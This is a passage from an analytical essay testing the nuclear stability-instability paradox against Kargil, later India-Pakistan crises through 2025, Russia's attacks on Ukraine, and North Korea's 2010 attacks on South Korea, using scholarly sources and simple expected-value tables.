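The red-line model, in which each side trusts the other not to let a small war become nuclear, fits some of the Pakistani testimony. Shireen Mazari, a Pakistani strategic analyst, told Kapur that each side knew there was a threshold it could not cross, which made limited warfare in Kashmir "a viable option". But the model does not fully explain the war. Wise points out that fighting over remote ridges did not come close to threatening either country's survival. If Indian leaders had felt as safe as the model implies, they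 should have been willing to attack elsewhere along the line. According to Wise, Christopher Watterson, who named the model, accepts that military and diplomatic concerns mattered more than fear of escalation in India's decision not to open another front.

In Kapur's reading, Pakistan relied on the danger that a full-scale war would turn nuclear, because India would have won a long conventional one. Kapur estimates that India could have had about 25 divisions against Pakistan's 21 after three weeks of mobilisation, and 28 against 21 after six. Bhutto's testimony supports this reading. She said that India could not have started a conventional war over Kashmir because it could have turned nuclear, which would have meant "suicide" for India.

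Jilani's testimony fits both readings. He said that the tests had ruled out a major war, which sounds like the red-line model, and also that Pakistan wanted the world to see how easily an incident in Kashmir could get out of hand. These statements are compatible, since a general can think his own incursion is nearly safe because he thinks an Indian invasion would be very dangerous. The interviews therefore cannot establish which belief mattered more.

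Sceptics can explain much of the war without nuclear weapons. Pakistan had already fought for Kashmir in 1947–48 and 1965. Tellis and colleagues list several likely motives for Kargil, including revenge for the defeat of 1971, India's occupation of Siachen, Indian shelling of a Pakistani road, and the wish to revive a flagging insurgency, as well as the wish to exploit a newly confirmed nuclear capability. Kapur answers that Pakistan stopped challenging India for control of Kashmir after 1971 and resumed only in the late 1980s, when it was acquiring that capability. But in the same years an insurgency broke out in Indian Kashmir, the Afghan war against the Soviet Union gave Pakistan a model for supporting it, and the end of the Cold War raised hopes of outside help. The timing therefore gives Kapur's argument some support, but it cannot separate the effect of nuclear weapons from the effects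 of these other changes.

Army politics may also have mattered. Four generals, including Musharraf, planned the operation so secretly that many other senior officers did not know of it. A wider discussion might have exposed the plan's weaknesses, especially the expectation that the world would accept the operation. Krepon writes that the war's outcome surprised Pakistan, as its outbreak had surprised India. The Belfer Center's *Diplomatic Fiasco* argues that Pakistan lost the military battle once it had failed to persuade other countries that its cause was just.

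If Pakistan's generals overrated the protection nuclear weapons gave them, the weapons would still have emboldened them, so misjudgment is compatible with the paradox. To rule the paradox out, a sceptic would have to show that the army would have attacked without nuclear weapons, and even Ganguly and Hagerty write that it probably would not have.

A more serious objection is that Kargil is only one war. It can show that nuclear weapons sometimes embolden a government, but not how often they do. Bailo and Goldsmith, who had already warned against relying on India and Pakistan, wrote in E-International Relations (2022) that the theory may owe its survival to Kargil, although experts disagree even about that case.

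Pakistan's planning papers from late 1998 and early 1999 would help decide between the readings, especially any estimate of how India would respond and why. If the generals expected India to counter-attack hard but trusted both sides to keep the war from becoming nuclear, that would support the red-line model. If they expected India to hold back because an invasion might lead to nuclear war, or planned to use foreign alarm to force negotiations, that would support Kapur's reading. A plan that relied only on surprise and high ground and did not mention nuclear weapons would favour the sceptics. Orders to the nuclear forces would also show whether the army meant to frighten India or only to guard against attack. India published its committee's report on the war within a year or so, but Pakistan has published nothing comparable.

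### The mobilisation of 2001–02

Five more crises followed between 2001 and 2025, each after an attack by militants whom India linked to Pakistan.

| Crisis | Trigger | Deepest Indian strike | Weapons India used | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Attacks on India's parliament and on an army camp at Kaluchak | None | Mobilisation only | Pakistani promises, then Indian withdrawal |
| 2008 | Gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai | None | None | Diplomatic pressure on Pakistan |
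| 2016 | Attack on an army base at Uri | Militant posts just across the Line of Control | Special forces | Pakistan denied that any raid had happened |
| 2019 | Bombing at Pulwama killed 40 paramilitary police | Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory | Guided bombs from aircraft | Pakistan struck back, then returned a captured pilot |
| 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam | Air bases well inside Pakistan, one of them at Rawalpindi | Cruise missiles, other air-launched weapons and drones | Ceasefire on the fourth day |

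After the attack on parliament in December 2001, India mobilised 500,000 troops, and about a million soldiers were soon facing each other. India demanded that Pakistan hand over twenty suspects, close the militants' training camps and stop them from crossing into Kashmir. In January it planned to strike the camps and seize ground in Pakistani Kashmir. After gunmen killed 32 people at Kaluchak in May, India expanded the plan so that three strike corps would drive into Pakistan from the desert state of Rajasthan and destroy the forces sent to stop them.

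Pakistan's nuclear weapons limited this plan but did not prevent it. V. K. Sood, a former vice chief of the Indian army, told Kapur that India could cut off the Pakistani provinces of Punjab and Sindh, but that Pakistan would then use nuclear weapons. The army therefore aimed to do lasting damage to Pakistan's forces without threatening the country with total defeat. Khalid Kidwai, the general who directed Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, had named the loss of "a large part" of its territory as grounds for nuclear use, and Indian planners had to guess how much territory that meant. They evidently thought that three corps could attack without provoking nuclear use. Such an offensive would have been far larger than the limited response that the Kargil planners had counted on.

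India never attacked. Richard Armitage, the American deputy secretary of state, got Musharraf, by then Pakistan's president, to promise a permanent end to infiltration into Indian Kashmir. Indian officials told Kapur that coercion had worked, and he gives this belief as the main reason they held back. India had also lost the advantage of surprise and did not want to anger the United States, which needed Pakistan for its war in Afghanistan. Kapur judges that nuclear weapons had little effect on the decision in January but played a secondary part in ending the crisis after May.

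Krepon is much less impressed with what India achieved, writing that the mobilisation ended without India's demands over terrorism and the suspects being met. Musharraf boasted that Pakistan had defeated an enemy without fighting a war, while Vijai Oberoi, a recently retired vice chief of the Indian army, complained that India had dragged the mobilisation out "like a Hindi film". Krepon worried that both governments, having claimed to win a contest of nerves, might be tempted into another.

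The Indian army concluded that it had moved too slowly. It began to plan quick, shallow offensives that would end before Pakistan could use nuclear weapons or foreign governments could intervene. This approach became known as Cold Start. Pakistan responded with the Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile first tested in 2011 and meant for use against advancing troops. Pakistan's response is close to what Powell's model predicts for a weak but resolute state.

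### From Mumbai to Balakot

In November 2008, ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, attacked hotels, a railway station and a Jewish centre in Mumbai. India did not strike back. Shivshankar Menon, then its foreign secretary, later wrote that he had at first urged a visible military response, perhaps against the group's headquarters at Muridke in Pakistani Punjab. He came to think the government was right to refuse, because restraint brought international support and a strike would have done little to stop terrorism.

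The red-line model predicts a limited Indian strike in 2008, because a raid on one militant compound was very unlikely to start a nuclear war. The Strategist's *India and Pakistan* (2019) attributes India's restraint first to Pakistan's conventional strength. It argues that Pakistan's army could stop a small operation from doing serious damage, which left India no acceptable way to punish Pakistan. On this view, larger operations might have hurt Pakistan, but the danger of nuclear war made them too risky.

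Tellis and colleagues predicted in 2001 that India would continue to show restraint despite occasional temptation to punish Pakistan militarily, and for fifteen years they were right. In September 2016, eleven days after the attack at Uri, Indian special forces crossed the Line of Control and raided what the government called launch pads for militants. India had carried out small raids across the line before, but this time it announced the raid publicly. Pakistan said that there had only been an exchange of fire across the line. India could therefore claim to have punished Pakistan without Pakistan needing to retaliate.

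Neither government could hide the 2019 clash. On 26 February, twelve days after the Pulwama bombing, Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant training camp near Balakot, its first air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory since 1971. India said it had killed many militants, but commercial satellite images showed the main buildings still standing. Pakistan sent its own aircraft the next day, shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured the pilot, whom it returned on 1 March. India claimed to have shot down a Pakistani F-16, which Pakistan denied. India also mistakenly shot down one of its own helicopters, killing seven people.

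Kargil partly explains why India chose air power in 2019. *Realignment and Indian Airpower Doctrine* traces a major change in Indian thinking to that war, after which India came to see air power as a decisive instrument in its own right. In 1999 the government had used aircraft only to support soldiers on its own side of the Line of Control, but twenty years later it used them to punish Pakistan without sending any soldiers.

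### Four days in May 2025

Early on 7 May 2025, about two weeks after the killings at Pahalgam, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani Kashmir. They included Muridke, which Menon had considered striking in 2008, and Bahawalpur, the base of another militant group, Jaish-e-Mohammed. India said it had hit no military facilities and did not want to escalate. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft that night in a large air battle in which both air forces mostly fired long-range missiles from their own airspace.

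India did not avoid military targets for long. Drone and missile attacks spread over the next two days, and India began to strike Pakistani air defences. On 10 May it hit several air bases, including Nur Khan at Rawalpindi, close to the Pakistani army's headquarters. Pakistan fired missiles and drones at Indian bases the same day. Pakistan also indicated that its National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons, would meet, but its defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned.

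Krepon had explained two decades earlier why air bases were dangerous targets. Pakistan kept most of its nuclear delivery systems at a few missile and air bases, and its planners regarded Indian air power as the quickest and most accurate way to destroy them. He also warned that heavy losses to the Pakistani air force in a limited war might cross a red line that nobody could predict. India denied hitting any nuclear site in 2025, and Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons. But Pakistani commanders could not have known at once whether the raid was an end in itself or the start of an attempt to disarm them.

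The two sides still disagree about their losses in the air.

| | Opponent's claim | What the owner admits | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian aircraft | Five, later six or more | Some losses, number not given | Wreckage of several aircraft, including a Rafale |
| Pakistani aircraft | Five fighters and one large aircraft, later more | None shot down | Satellite images of damaged hangars and runways |

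India's chief of defence staff, Anil Chauhan, acknowledged on 31 May that India had lost aircraft but rejected the claim that it had lost six. The head of the French air force, which also flies the Rafale, said he had seen evidence pointing to three losses. India published its own main claim only in August and has released little evidence for it. The satellite images support India's account of the strikes on the bases much better than its count of aircraft destroyed, because damage to a hangar does not prove that it held an aircraft. Each government reported a few dozen deaths on its own side, most of them civilians, and claimed to have killed many more of the other side's soldiers or militants.

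False information also spread during the fighting. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz describe AI-generated audio in which a senior Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. It circulated in the hours after India's strikes on 10 May, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. They think such material could easily have prolonged the conflict, but they cite no sign that either government acted on it. They also report an Indian officer's claim that an AI targeting system had been 94% accurate, and calculate that one strike in seventeen might have been wrong. That calculation assumes the figure describes strikes, but it could equally describe how often the software identified an object correctly before anyone decided whether to attack it.

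The United States at first stayed out of the conflict, which Vice President JD Vance called "fundamentally none of our business" on 8 May. Two days later American officials were telephoning both governments, and President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did. The Kashmir Times notes that he has since boasted of bringing both sides to their senses. India says that the two armies' directors of military operations agreed the ceasefire in a direct call. Both accounts could be true, since American pressure may have led to the call. Nazir and Imtiaz write that the two countries lack an adequate crisis hotline, but Krepon records that a line between the two directors already existed in 2004, when the governments agreed to upgrade it.

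### India's own limited attacks

If fear of nuclear war keeps India from answering a small attack with a large one, it should restrain Pakistan in the same way. Between 2008 and 2025 India went from no strike to a ground raid, then a single bombing, and finally several days of missile attacks. After the ceasefire its prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that India would answer future terrorist attacks with force and would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". India appears to have learned to use limited force below the nuclear threshold, as Pakistan had at Kargil.

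Other changes could have produced the same sequence. Modi's government, in power since 2014, had promised to be tougher on Pakistan. India had bought or built weapons that could hit a compound from far away, which reduced the need to send soldiers or pilots across the border. India had also become a more valuable partner to the United States. Riedel's *How the 1999 Kargil conflict redefined US-India ties* dates the start of that partnership to Clinton's intervention. None of this required Indian leaders to think differently about nuclear risk, though their discussions before each strike would show whether they did.

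Whether the strikes deter Pakistan depends on how much damage they do. In the earlier worked example, a nuclear stalemate left the attacker with an expected gain of 10. If the victim answers 80% of attacks with a limited strike that inflicts a loss of 10, the attacker's expected gain falls to 2, so attacking is still worthwhile. If each strike inflicts a loss of 30, the attacker can expect to lose 14 and should not attack. But heavier strikes are also more likely to start a larger war. If they add 0.1% to the chance of a nuclear war in which each side would lose 10,000, retaliating also adds 10 to the victim's expected losses.

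India's 2016 raid did not prevent the Pulwama bombing, and its bombing of Balakot did not prevent the killings at Pahalgam. The strikes may still have prevented other attacks, since nobody knows how many would have happened without them. But the continued attacks suggest that the strikes had not harmed Pakistan enough to stop them, and India's decision to strike harder each time is consistent with that.

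The calculation also assumes that Pakistan's government decides when militants attack. Kapur argues that Pakistan nurtured the groups behind the attacks of 2001 and 2002, but does not claim it ordered those attacks. Krepon warns that extremists in both countries would see a crisis as an opportunity. If India always responds to a major attack with force, a group that wants a war can start one by killing enough people. India has so far kept some freedom to choose whether to retaliate. When a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025 and killed more than ten people, the government called it a terrorist attack but did not bomb Pakistan in the weeks that followed.

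## Crimea, Ukraine and South Korea as tests on non-nuclear targets

India can answer a Pakistani attack with its own nuclear weapons. South Korea in 2010 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 had none, so their attackers had to think mainly about what the United States would do. If the paradox holds for such targets, an attacker should feel freer to strike because the risk of nuclear war keeps the United States from fighting, and American leaders should cite that risk as a reason for holding back. The usual rival explanation is that the attacker cared more about the outcome and had stronger local forces. In that case, the United States would have stayed out even if nobody had nuclear weapons.

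South Korea has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1953, but Ukraine had none. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. In return Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but none promised to fight for Ukraine. The Russian attacks therefore test whether a nuclear power is free to attack a third state, but not whether a binding defence guarantee fails under a nuclear stalemate.

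### Crimea, 2014

In February 2014, after months of protests, Ukraine's president Viktor Yanukovych fled the capital. Soldiers in unmarked uniforms then took control of Ukrainian military sites in Crimea, and in March Russia annexed the peninsula after a hasty referendum. Russia at first denied that the soldiers were its own, but Vladimir Putin later said he had sent special forces, marines and paratroopers under cover of protecting Russia's naval bases there. He claimed that their number never exceeded the 20,000 that Russia's basing agreement with Ukraine allowed.

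A year after the referendum, Putin said in a television documentary that he had been ready to put Russian nuclear forces on alert, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Putin says he was prepared to raise nuclear alert during Crimea crisis*. An alert would have made sense mainly as a warning to outside powers, so the remark suggests that he had at least considered that the West might intervene. But an alert he never announced could not have deterred anyone in 2014. Hiding the soldiers' identity also fits poorly with the brinkmanship model, in which an attacker wants its opponent to see the danger.

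Barack Obama ruled out a military response in the week Russia annexed Crimea. The Hill's *Obama's promise* reports that he did so because he thought fighting Russia would be neither appropriate nor good for Ukraine. In a later interview, which Brookings (2016) summarises, he said that Ukraine was a core interest for Russia but not for the United States, and that as a non-NATO country it was vulnerable to Russian military domination. He may well have had Russia's nuclear arsenal in mind, but the reasons he gave could also have kept him out of a war with a non-nuclear Russia.

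The patron's side of the earlier worked example helps separate the two explanations. Leaving out nuclear risk, the patron gains qS − k + F from fighting, where q is the chance of saving the client, S is the client's value, k is what the patron loses by fighting and F is what it loses by staying out. The table uses invented values, with k at 20 and the harm from nuclear war at 10,000.

| Case | q | S | F | Gain from fighting before nuclear risk | Tolerable risk |
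|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea, 2014 | 10% | 50 | 0 | −15 | None |
| Ukraine, 2022 | 70% | 50 | 0 | 15 | 0.15% |
| Ukraine, 2022, at half the value | 70% | 25 | 0 | −2.5 | None |
| A Baltic member of NATO | 30% | 50 | 100 | 95 | 0.95% |

Russia already had bases in Crimea and took the peninsula within weeks, so the United States had little chance of saving it. With a q of 10%, the patron would stay out even if nuclear war were impossible. Crimea is therefore consistent with the paradox, but equally consistent with the rival explanation.

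### The invasion of 2022

Russia drew far more attention to its nuclear weapons in 2022. On 8 February Putin reminded NATO that Russia was one of the world's leading nuclear powers, and on 19 February he attended a heavily filmed exercise of its strategic forces. When he announced the invasion five days later, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences unlike any in their history. He then ordered the nuclear forces onto alert, and his foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that a third world war would be nuclear. The United States postponed a missile test to reassure Moscow. France sent two more nuclear-armed submarines to sea without announcing it, leaving three of its four on patrol.

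Voice of America, the US government broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between the invasion and December 2024. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that only one of them was serious. He asks whether a statement comes from the leader who can order a launch and makes a clear demand, whether the state's losses meet its own criteria for nuclear use, and whether the state would have to act at once. When assessing physical steps, he looks for secrecy, rarity and signs that a government is preparing an attack rather than protecting its weapons. By these standards, the February alert was a gesture meant to be seen. In nearly every case the media reported as a threat, Western officials said they had detected no preparations for nuclear use.

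The exception came in September 2022, when Ukrainian forces were routing the Russian army in the Kharkiv and Kherson regions. Putin said that Russia would use every weapon it had to defend its territorial integrity and that he was not bluffing. American intelligence agencies had intercepted Russian military communications, and they told President Joe Biden that there was up to a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons against Ukrainian targets if its lines collapsed and its control of Crimea was in doubt.

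That estimate was conditional on a collapse of that kind, so if the collapse had a 10% chance of happening, the overall chance of nuclear use would have been at most 5%. Even so, the estimate implied that Ukrainian success raised the danger, which gave the United States a reason to want Russia to lose slowly. Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November, six weeks after declaring the region part of its territory, and used no nuclear weapon. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* attributes Putin's restraint to advice from his commanders and public pressure from China and India, and probably to private American pressure as well.

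The American decision to stay out came before most of these signals. In the months before the invasion, Biden made a firm commitment not to send troops, in order to reduce the chance of an all-out war with Russia (Stein 2022, *Can the West Save Kyiv Without Starting a War With Russia?*). His reason is much closer to the paradox than Obama's was. Russia's arsenal may have mattered more than Putin's warnings at the start of the invasion, which came too late to cause the decision but may have helped to keep it in place.

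*Has the Forgotten "Stability-Instability Paradox" Belatedly Reared Its Ugly Head in Ukraine?* (2023) notes that Putin appeared confident that nuclear threats would keep NATO out, and concludes that he seems to have been right. But Putin had other reasons for confidence. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, Russia planned to take Kyiv within days and the whole country within weeks or months. An attacker who expects to win that quickly may think that other governments will be too late to help, whatever weapons they have.

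Much of the public debate about the war's causes concerns NATO's enlargement and Russia's wish to regain lost status. The paradox is compatible with either motive, because it concerns only why Russia thought it could attack safely. The competing explanation is that the West would not have fought for Ukraine even without the nuclear danger. In the table, a patron that values Ukraine at 50 stays out because of that danger, while one that values it at 25 would stay out anyway. Western governments spent heavily on weapons for Ukraine and accepted the costs of severe sanctions, so they plainly cared about the outcome, but that does not prove they would have sent soldiers to die for it. Even so, the evidence for the paradox is stronger in 2022 than in 2014, because Ukraine's army held out and NATO's air forces could have made a large difference.

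### How the limits on weapons loosened

In the spring of 2023, Western governments were still refusing to give Ukraine combat aircraft and longer-range missiles, and they worried openly about how Putin would react to outright defeat. Britain supplied long-range cruise missiles that May. Ukraine fired its first American ATACMS ballistic missiles in October, and its first F-16s arrived in the summer of 2024.

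In November 2024 the United States allowed Ukraine to fire ATACMS missiles deep into Russia. According to UnHerd, Russia responded by firing what it called a new ballistic missile, with conventional warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia also loosened its nuclear doctrine to say that it might use nuclear weapons after a conventional attack by a state with a nuclear-armed supporter, such as Ukraine. It did not carry out this threat.

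Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, argues that Russian nuclear signalling constrained Biden's military support to Ukraine, but that by late October 2025 it had failed to intimidate Donald Trump and had backfired. The long delays in arms deliveries suggest that fear of escalation mattered, although limited stocks and the time needed to train pilots also held back some deliveries.

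The earlier caution may have been justified even though Russia did not retaliate with nuclear weapons. A missile that was fairly safe to supply when the front was stable might have been more dangerous to supply in September 2022, when the Russian army was in retreat. Western governments may also have reduced the risk by increasing their support slowly, since Russia had time to move aircraft and ammunition out of range and no single delivery threatened it with sudden defeat. But Ukraine lost soldiers and territory as a result of the delay, so Russia's nuclear arsenal may have helped Russia on the battlefield without permanently keeping any weapon out of Ukraine.

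### The NATO members next door

In a speech in Brussels in March 2014, Obama distinguished between NATO members and Ukraine. He said NATO countries would never stand alone, and pointed to the alliance's air patrols over the Baltic states and its reinforcements in Poland. According to DVIDS, the American military's media service, he also said that Ukraine was not an ally and that military force would not dislodge Russia from Crimea.

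Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022 but has not invaded any NATO member. The Baltic states would have been easier to conquer. Their armies are much smaller than Ukraine's, and in the RAND war game described earlier, Russian forces quickly closed in on two of their capitals. The United States and Russia are in the same nuclear stalemate whichever country Russia attacks, so the stalemate cannot explain why Russia attacked Ukraine but not the Baltic states.

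The treaty may explain it. In the table, the patron has only a 30% chance of saving the Baltic state and values it no more than Ukraine. Yet the patron tolerates over six times as much risk for the Baltic state, because it would lose so much by breaking its promise. If Russian leaders see the alliance this way, a nuclear stalemate leaves clients without a treaty exposed, but treaties still offer some protection.

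Russia may also want Ukraine more than it wants the neighbours that belong to NATO. Putin called Crimea historical Russian land, and if Russia never planned to invade those neighbours, the treaty did not deter it. Finland complicates the comparison further, because it shared a long border with Russia and stayed outside NATO until 2023, yet Russia did not invade it in those years either. The nuclear stalemate endangers a country without a treaty only if that country also has something its neighbour badly wants.

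### Opposite advice from the same theory

Scholars drew conflicting advice from the paradox in the first months of the invasion. Kydd (2022), in *Will NATO Fight Russia Over Ukraine?*, thought it offered some hope. He divides conflict into low (terrorism and proxy wars), medium (direct conventional war) and high (nuclear war) levels. He argues that a nuclear threat is most believable when a state is losing a major conventional war and its survival is in danger. The stronger side therefore cannot safely start such a war, and the weaker side can get away with low-level attacks. This is close to Kapur's argument about Pakistan.

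In Kydd's account, NATO is the stronger side, but Russia's nuclear weapons deter it from attacking Russia directly. That leaves Russia free to invade Ukraine, which is neither a NATO member nor a vital American interest. It also leaves the West free to arm Ukraine and impose sanctions, just as the superpowers armed each other's enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan. The war counts as low-level conflict for NATO, even though Ukraine is fighting for its survival.

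Kydd draws the line at direct fighting between NATO and Russian forces, which a no-fly zone over Ukraine would have required. In a poll of international relations scholars that he cites, 40% thought such a zone would lead to a large conventional war, and 13% thought it could lead to nuclear war. He also saw a danger that his three levels do not capture. Losing in Ukraine would not destroy Russia but might end Putin's rule, so Putin could have personal reasons to take risks that his country did not share.

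Emma Ashford and Joshua Shifrinson used the same theory to warn that states in a nuclear stalemate "might be more willing to escalate in conventional terms" (quoted by Kydd). *How the War in Ukraine Could Get Much Worse* (Ashford and Shifrinson 2022) describes an "insecurity spiral", in which each side's attempt to protect itself threatens the other. Western governments armed Ukraine because Russia had invaded, and Russia then saw Ukraine becoming a de facto American ally. Ashford and Shifrinson warned that NATO and Russian troops might clash by accident, or that Russia might attack the supply routes for Western weapons. They recommended ending the war at the first real opportunity, perhaps by lifting some of the harshest sanctions in return.

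The disagreement is about which level of violence a stalemate encourages. Ashford and Shifrinson are closer to Snyder's wording, since he expected nuclear rivals to be less inhibited about starting conventional war. Kydd thinks conventional war between the rivals is itself too dangerous, so violence will stay below that level. NATO and Russia had not gone to war with each other by December 2026, which fits his prediction. But even if the risk of war had been 5% a year, the chance of no war over that period would have been about 78%, so his critics were not necessarily wrong to worry.

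In *Ignore the Paradox*, published by E-International Relations, Bailo and Goldsmith advise policymakers to drop the theory altogether. Besides its weak statistical record, they object that the theory does not define low, medium and high levels of conflict, so governments cannot use it to judge which kinds of help are safe. They also point out that Kydd treats Kargil as a low-level conflict, although Indian and Pakistani troops fought each other directly there. If Kargil was low-level, the theory gives no reason to set NATO's limit at direct fighting.

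They also object that simpler theories explain the same behaviour. Ordinary nuclear deterrence explains why NATO and Russia avoid all-out war, because both know it would be suicidal. Conventional deterrence predicts that the weaker side will be cautious, while in their account the paradox assumes that nuclear weapons embolden that side. They thought Russia was being cautious, so they favoured more military pressure, including advanced Western weapons, combined with a way for Putin to end the war without losing power at home.

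The objection about vagueness is hard to answer. The one about conventional deterrence is less convincing, because Russia was weaker than NATO but, at least on paper, much stronger than Ukraine alone. Conventional deterrence should have made Russia cautious only if its leaders expected NATO to fight, and the paradox is an attempt to explain why they might not have expected that. Bailo and Goldsmith accept that the theory implies Russia would not have invaded in a world without nuclear weapons, but they doubt that anyone has shown this to be true.

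They also wrote in 2022 that they believed Russia would use nuclear weapons only if its existence were threatened, and that neither the war nor NATO membership for Finland and Sweden did that. Both countries have since joined, and Russia has not attacked them. The judgement about the war looked less certain a few months later, when American intelligence agencies told Biden that the chance of Russian nuclear use was up to 50%.

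### Kursk and the limits of the shield

In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region, and within a week Ukraine claimed to hold about 1,000 square kilometres of it. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons of its own and was invading a state with thousands. If nuclear weapons protected all of their owner's territory, Ukraine should have been deterred, or Russia should have responded with a nuclear strike or at least a serious threat of one. Russia fought back with conventional forces, later with the help of North Korean troops, and drove the Ukrainians out in 2025.

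In September 2022, Putin said he would defend Russia's territorial integrity with every available weapon. Ukraine's Kursk incursion violated that integrity, but he used only conventional weapons in response. He may have judged that a nuclear strike would achieve little militarily and would lose him China's support. Russia could also bear the losses, since Ukraine had taken a rural border area and could not march on Moscow.

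The red-line model can accommodate Ukraine's incursion into Russia if Russia reserves nuclear weapons for threats to the survival of the state and leaves the defense of border districts to its army. Ukraine did roughly what Pakistan had done to India at Kargil, taking a limited piece of land in the expectation that the response would stay limited. Unlike Pakistan, Ukraine could not threaten nuclear retaliation, so it relied on everything else that made nuclear use unattractive to Russia, including whatever Russia feared the United States would do. The incursion does not show how Russia would have reacted to a defeat that its army could not reverse.

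Crimea has come closer to testing that. The 2022 estimate treated a threat to Russia's control of the peninsula as one of the conditions for nuclear use. On 17 and 19 November 2026, Ukrainian strikes destroyed a section of the Crimean Bridge, which links the peninsula to Russia. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says*, Putin later rejected a proposed ceasefire covering energy facilities and Black Sea shipping. Russia promised a painful response and kept attacking Ukrainian cities with drones and missiles. But it still held Crimea, and damage to one supply route threatens that control much less than a Ukrainian army on the peninsula would.

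By early December 2026, Russia controlled about a fifth of Ukraine, and the front had moved little in two years. *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* (Cole, 2026) cites an analyst who found that Ukraine had made net territorial gains in at least three months of the year and that Russia lost 54,000 troops in October alone. Talks in Abu Dhabi in November produced an agreement to exchange prisoners but no progress on Russia's demand that Ukraine give up the rest of the Donbas, its eastern industrial region. American, European and Ukrainian officials met on 4 December to prepare for further talks. *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that those talks had no set date.

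Russia has therefore gained much less from nearly five years of fighting than it set out to take. Its nuclear weapons may have kept NATO's armies out of the war, but they did not make the Ukrainians surrender. Western support for Ukraine also depends on more than nuclear danger, so if it now shrinks, Russia's nuclear threats will not necessarily be the cause. LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?* reports that Trump has called Putin a friend and told European leaders to stop arming Ukraine.

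### South Korea, 2010

Ukraine had no defence treaty to protect it when it was attacked by Russia, which has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. North Korea was poor and had carried out only two nuclear tests, in 2006 and 2009, but it still attacked South Korea, which had a defence treaty with the United States and American troops on its soil. That attack was on a much smaller scale than Russia's.

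In January 2010 North Korean artillery shells landed in the sea near South Korean islands, north of the Northern Limit Line, the disputed sea boundary between the two countries. The Cheonan sank on 26 March, killing 46 people. An investigation led by South Korea blamed a North Korean torpedo, but North Korea denied responsibility. In August North Korean shells fell south of the line. On 23 November North Korea bombarded Yeonpyeong, an inhabited South Korean island, killing two marines and two civilians. South Korea fired back and said it would change its rules of engagement.

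Pollack (2010), in *Korea*, interpreted these events as an example of the stability–instability paradox. He thought North Korea was testing South Korea's tolerance in small steps, since neither the January nor the August firing had brought more than a verbal response. As in the brinkmanship model, the side less afraid of risk had the advantage. North Korea had wanted a nuclear deterrent as protection against an American invasion, but the deterrent could also protect it while it made limited attacks.

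The obvious rival explanation for South Korea's restraint is North Korean artillery. Seoul is within its range, so a large war would be terrible for South Korea even if nobody used a nuclear weapon. Suppose South Korea values full-scale retaliation at 100 and puts the expected harm from the shelling of Seoul at 500. It should then hold back even if the nuclear risk is zero. North Korea also made bolder attacks before it had nuclear weapons. From the 1960s to the 1980s, it tried to assassinate South Korean presidents, seized an American ship, shot down an American aircraft and blew up an airliner. In *North Korea, Nuclear Weapons, and the Stability-Instability Paradox*, Roehrig (2016) concludes that it is unclear whether nuclear weapons made North Korea more tolerant of risk, and notes that some people think they made it more cautious.

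Pollack replies that the artillery was in place throughout, but the worst attacks stopped in the late 1980s. He follows the American scholar Victor Cha in suggesting that the second nuclear test, more successful than the first, helps to explain why they resumed. The timing fits, but other things changed too. North Korea lost its superpower ally at the end of the Cold War, which may have made it careful. From about 1998 South Korea pursued a policy of engagement that gave the North little reason to attack, and relations worsened again around 2008. The lull was also incomplete, since the two navies fought near the same boundary in 1999 and 2002, before North Korea's first nuclear test. They fought there again in November 2009, and the North fared worse, so revenge is another possible motive for sinking the Cheonan.

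North Korea did not have a secure second strike in 2010. Pollack acknowledged that most Western experts did not assume it could fit a nuclear warhead on a missile. It had no proven means of reaching the American mainland, and its few devices might not have survived an American attack. Years later it developed nuclear-capable missiles with that range, and in 2018 the Carnegie Endowment described them as a threat to the credibility of America's promise to defend South Korea. The standard form of the paradox assumes a nuclear stalemate, so it does not cover the 2010 attacks.

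A looser version needs only some chance that a war would turn nuclear. Even one crude bomb delivered to Seoul or a Japanese port would be catastrophic, and neither government could rule out North Korea's ability to deliver one. But the artillery was already a sufficient reason for restraint. *Stability-Instability Paradox and the Korean Peninsula* (2023), a case study of the Yeonpyeong shelling, finds that the paradox does not yet fully apply to Korea but is becoming more relevant. It predicts that the red-line model will fit best, with little danger of deliberate nuclear escalation.

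The American guarantee did not prevent either deadly attack, but neither was an attempt to conquer South Korea. A treaty can deter an invasion and still leave an ally exposed to attacks too small to justify a war.

In the fifteen years after North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong, it did not kill South Koreans on that scale again, even once its missiles could reach American cities. If its growing arsenal were making such attacks safer, they should have become more frequent or more deadly after that. South Korea's threat of heavier retaliation may have helped prevent them. Roy (2023) offers another explanation, describing North Korea's nuclear strategy as essentially defensive and arguing that its nuclear threats lack credibility unless the United States and South Korea invade to overthrow the regime. If North Korea expects its enemies to doubt those threats, it has little reason to rely on them to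 deter retaliation when it shells an island.

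## When the stronger power attacks its rival's partners

In Ukraine, Russia was the attacker and the United States had to decide whether to fight for a country it had not promised to defend. The roles were reversed in Serbia, Syria and Iran, where the United States and its allies attacked governments that looked to Moscow for support. With the United States as the leader and Russia as the patron, these cases are the closest precedents for a technologically superior state coercing the partners of a nuclear-armed rival that lags behind.

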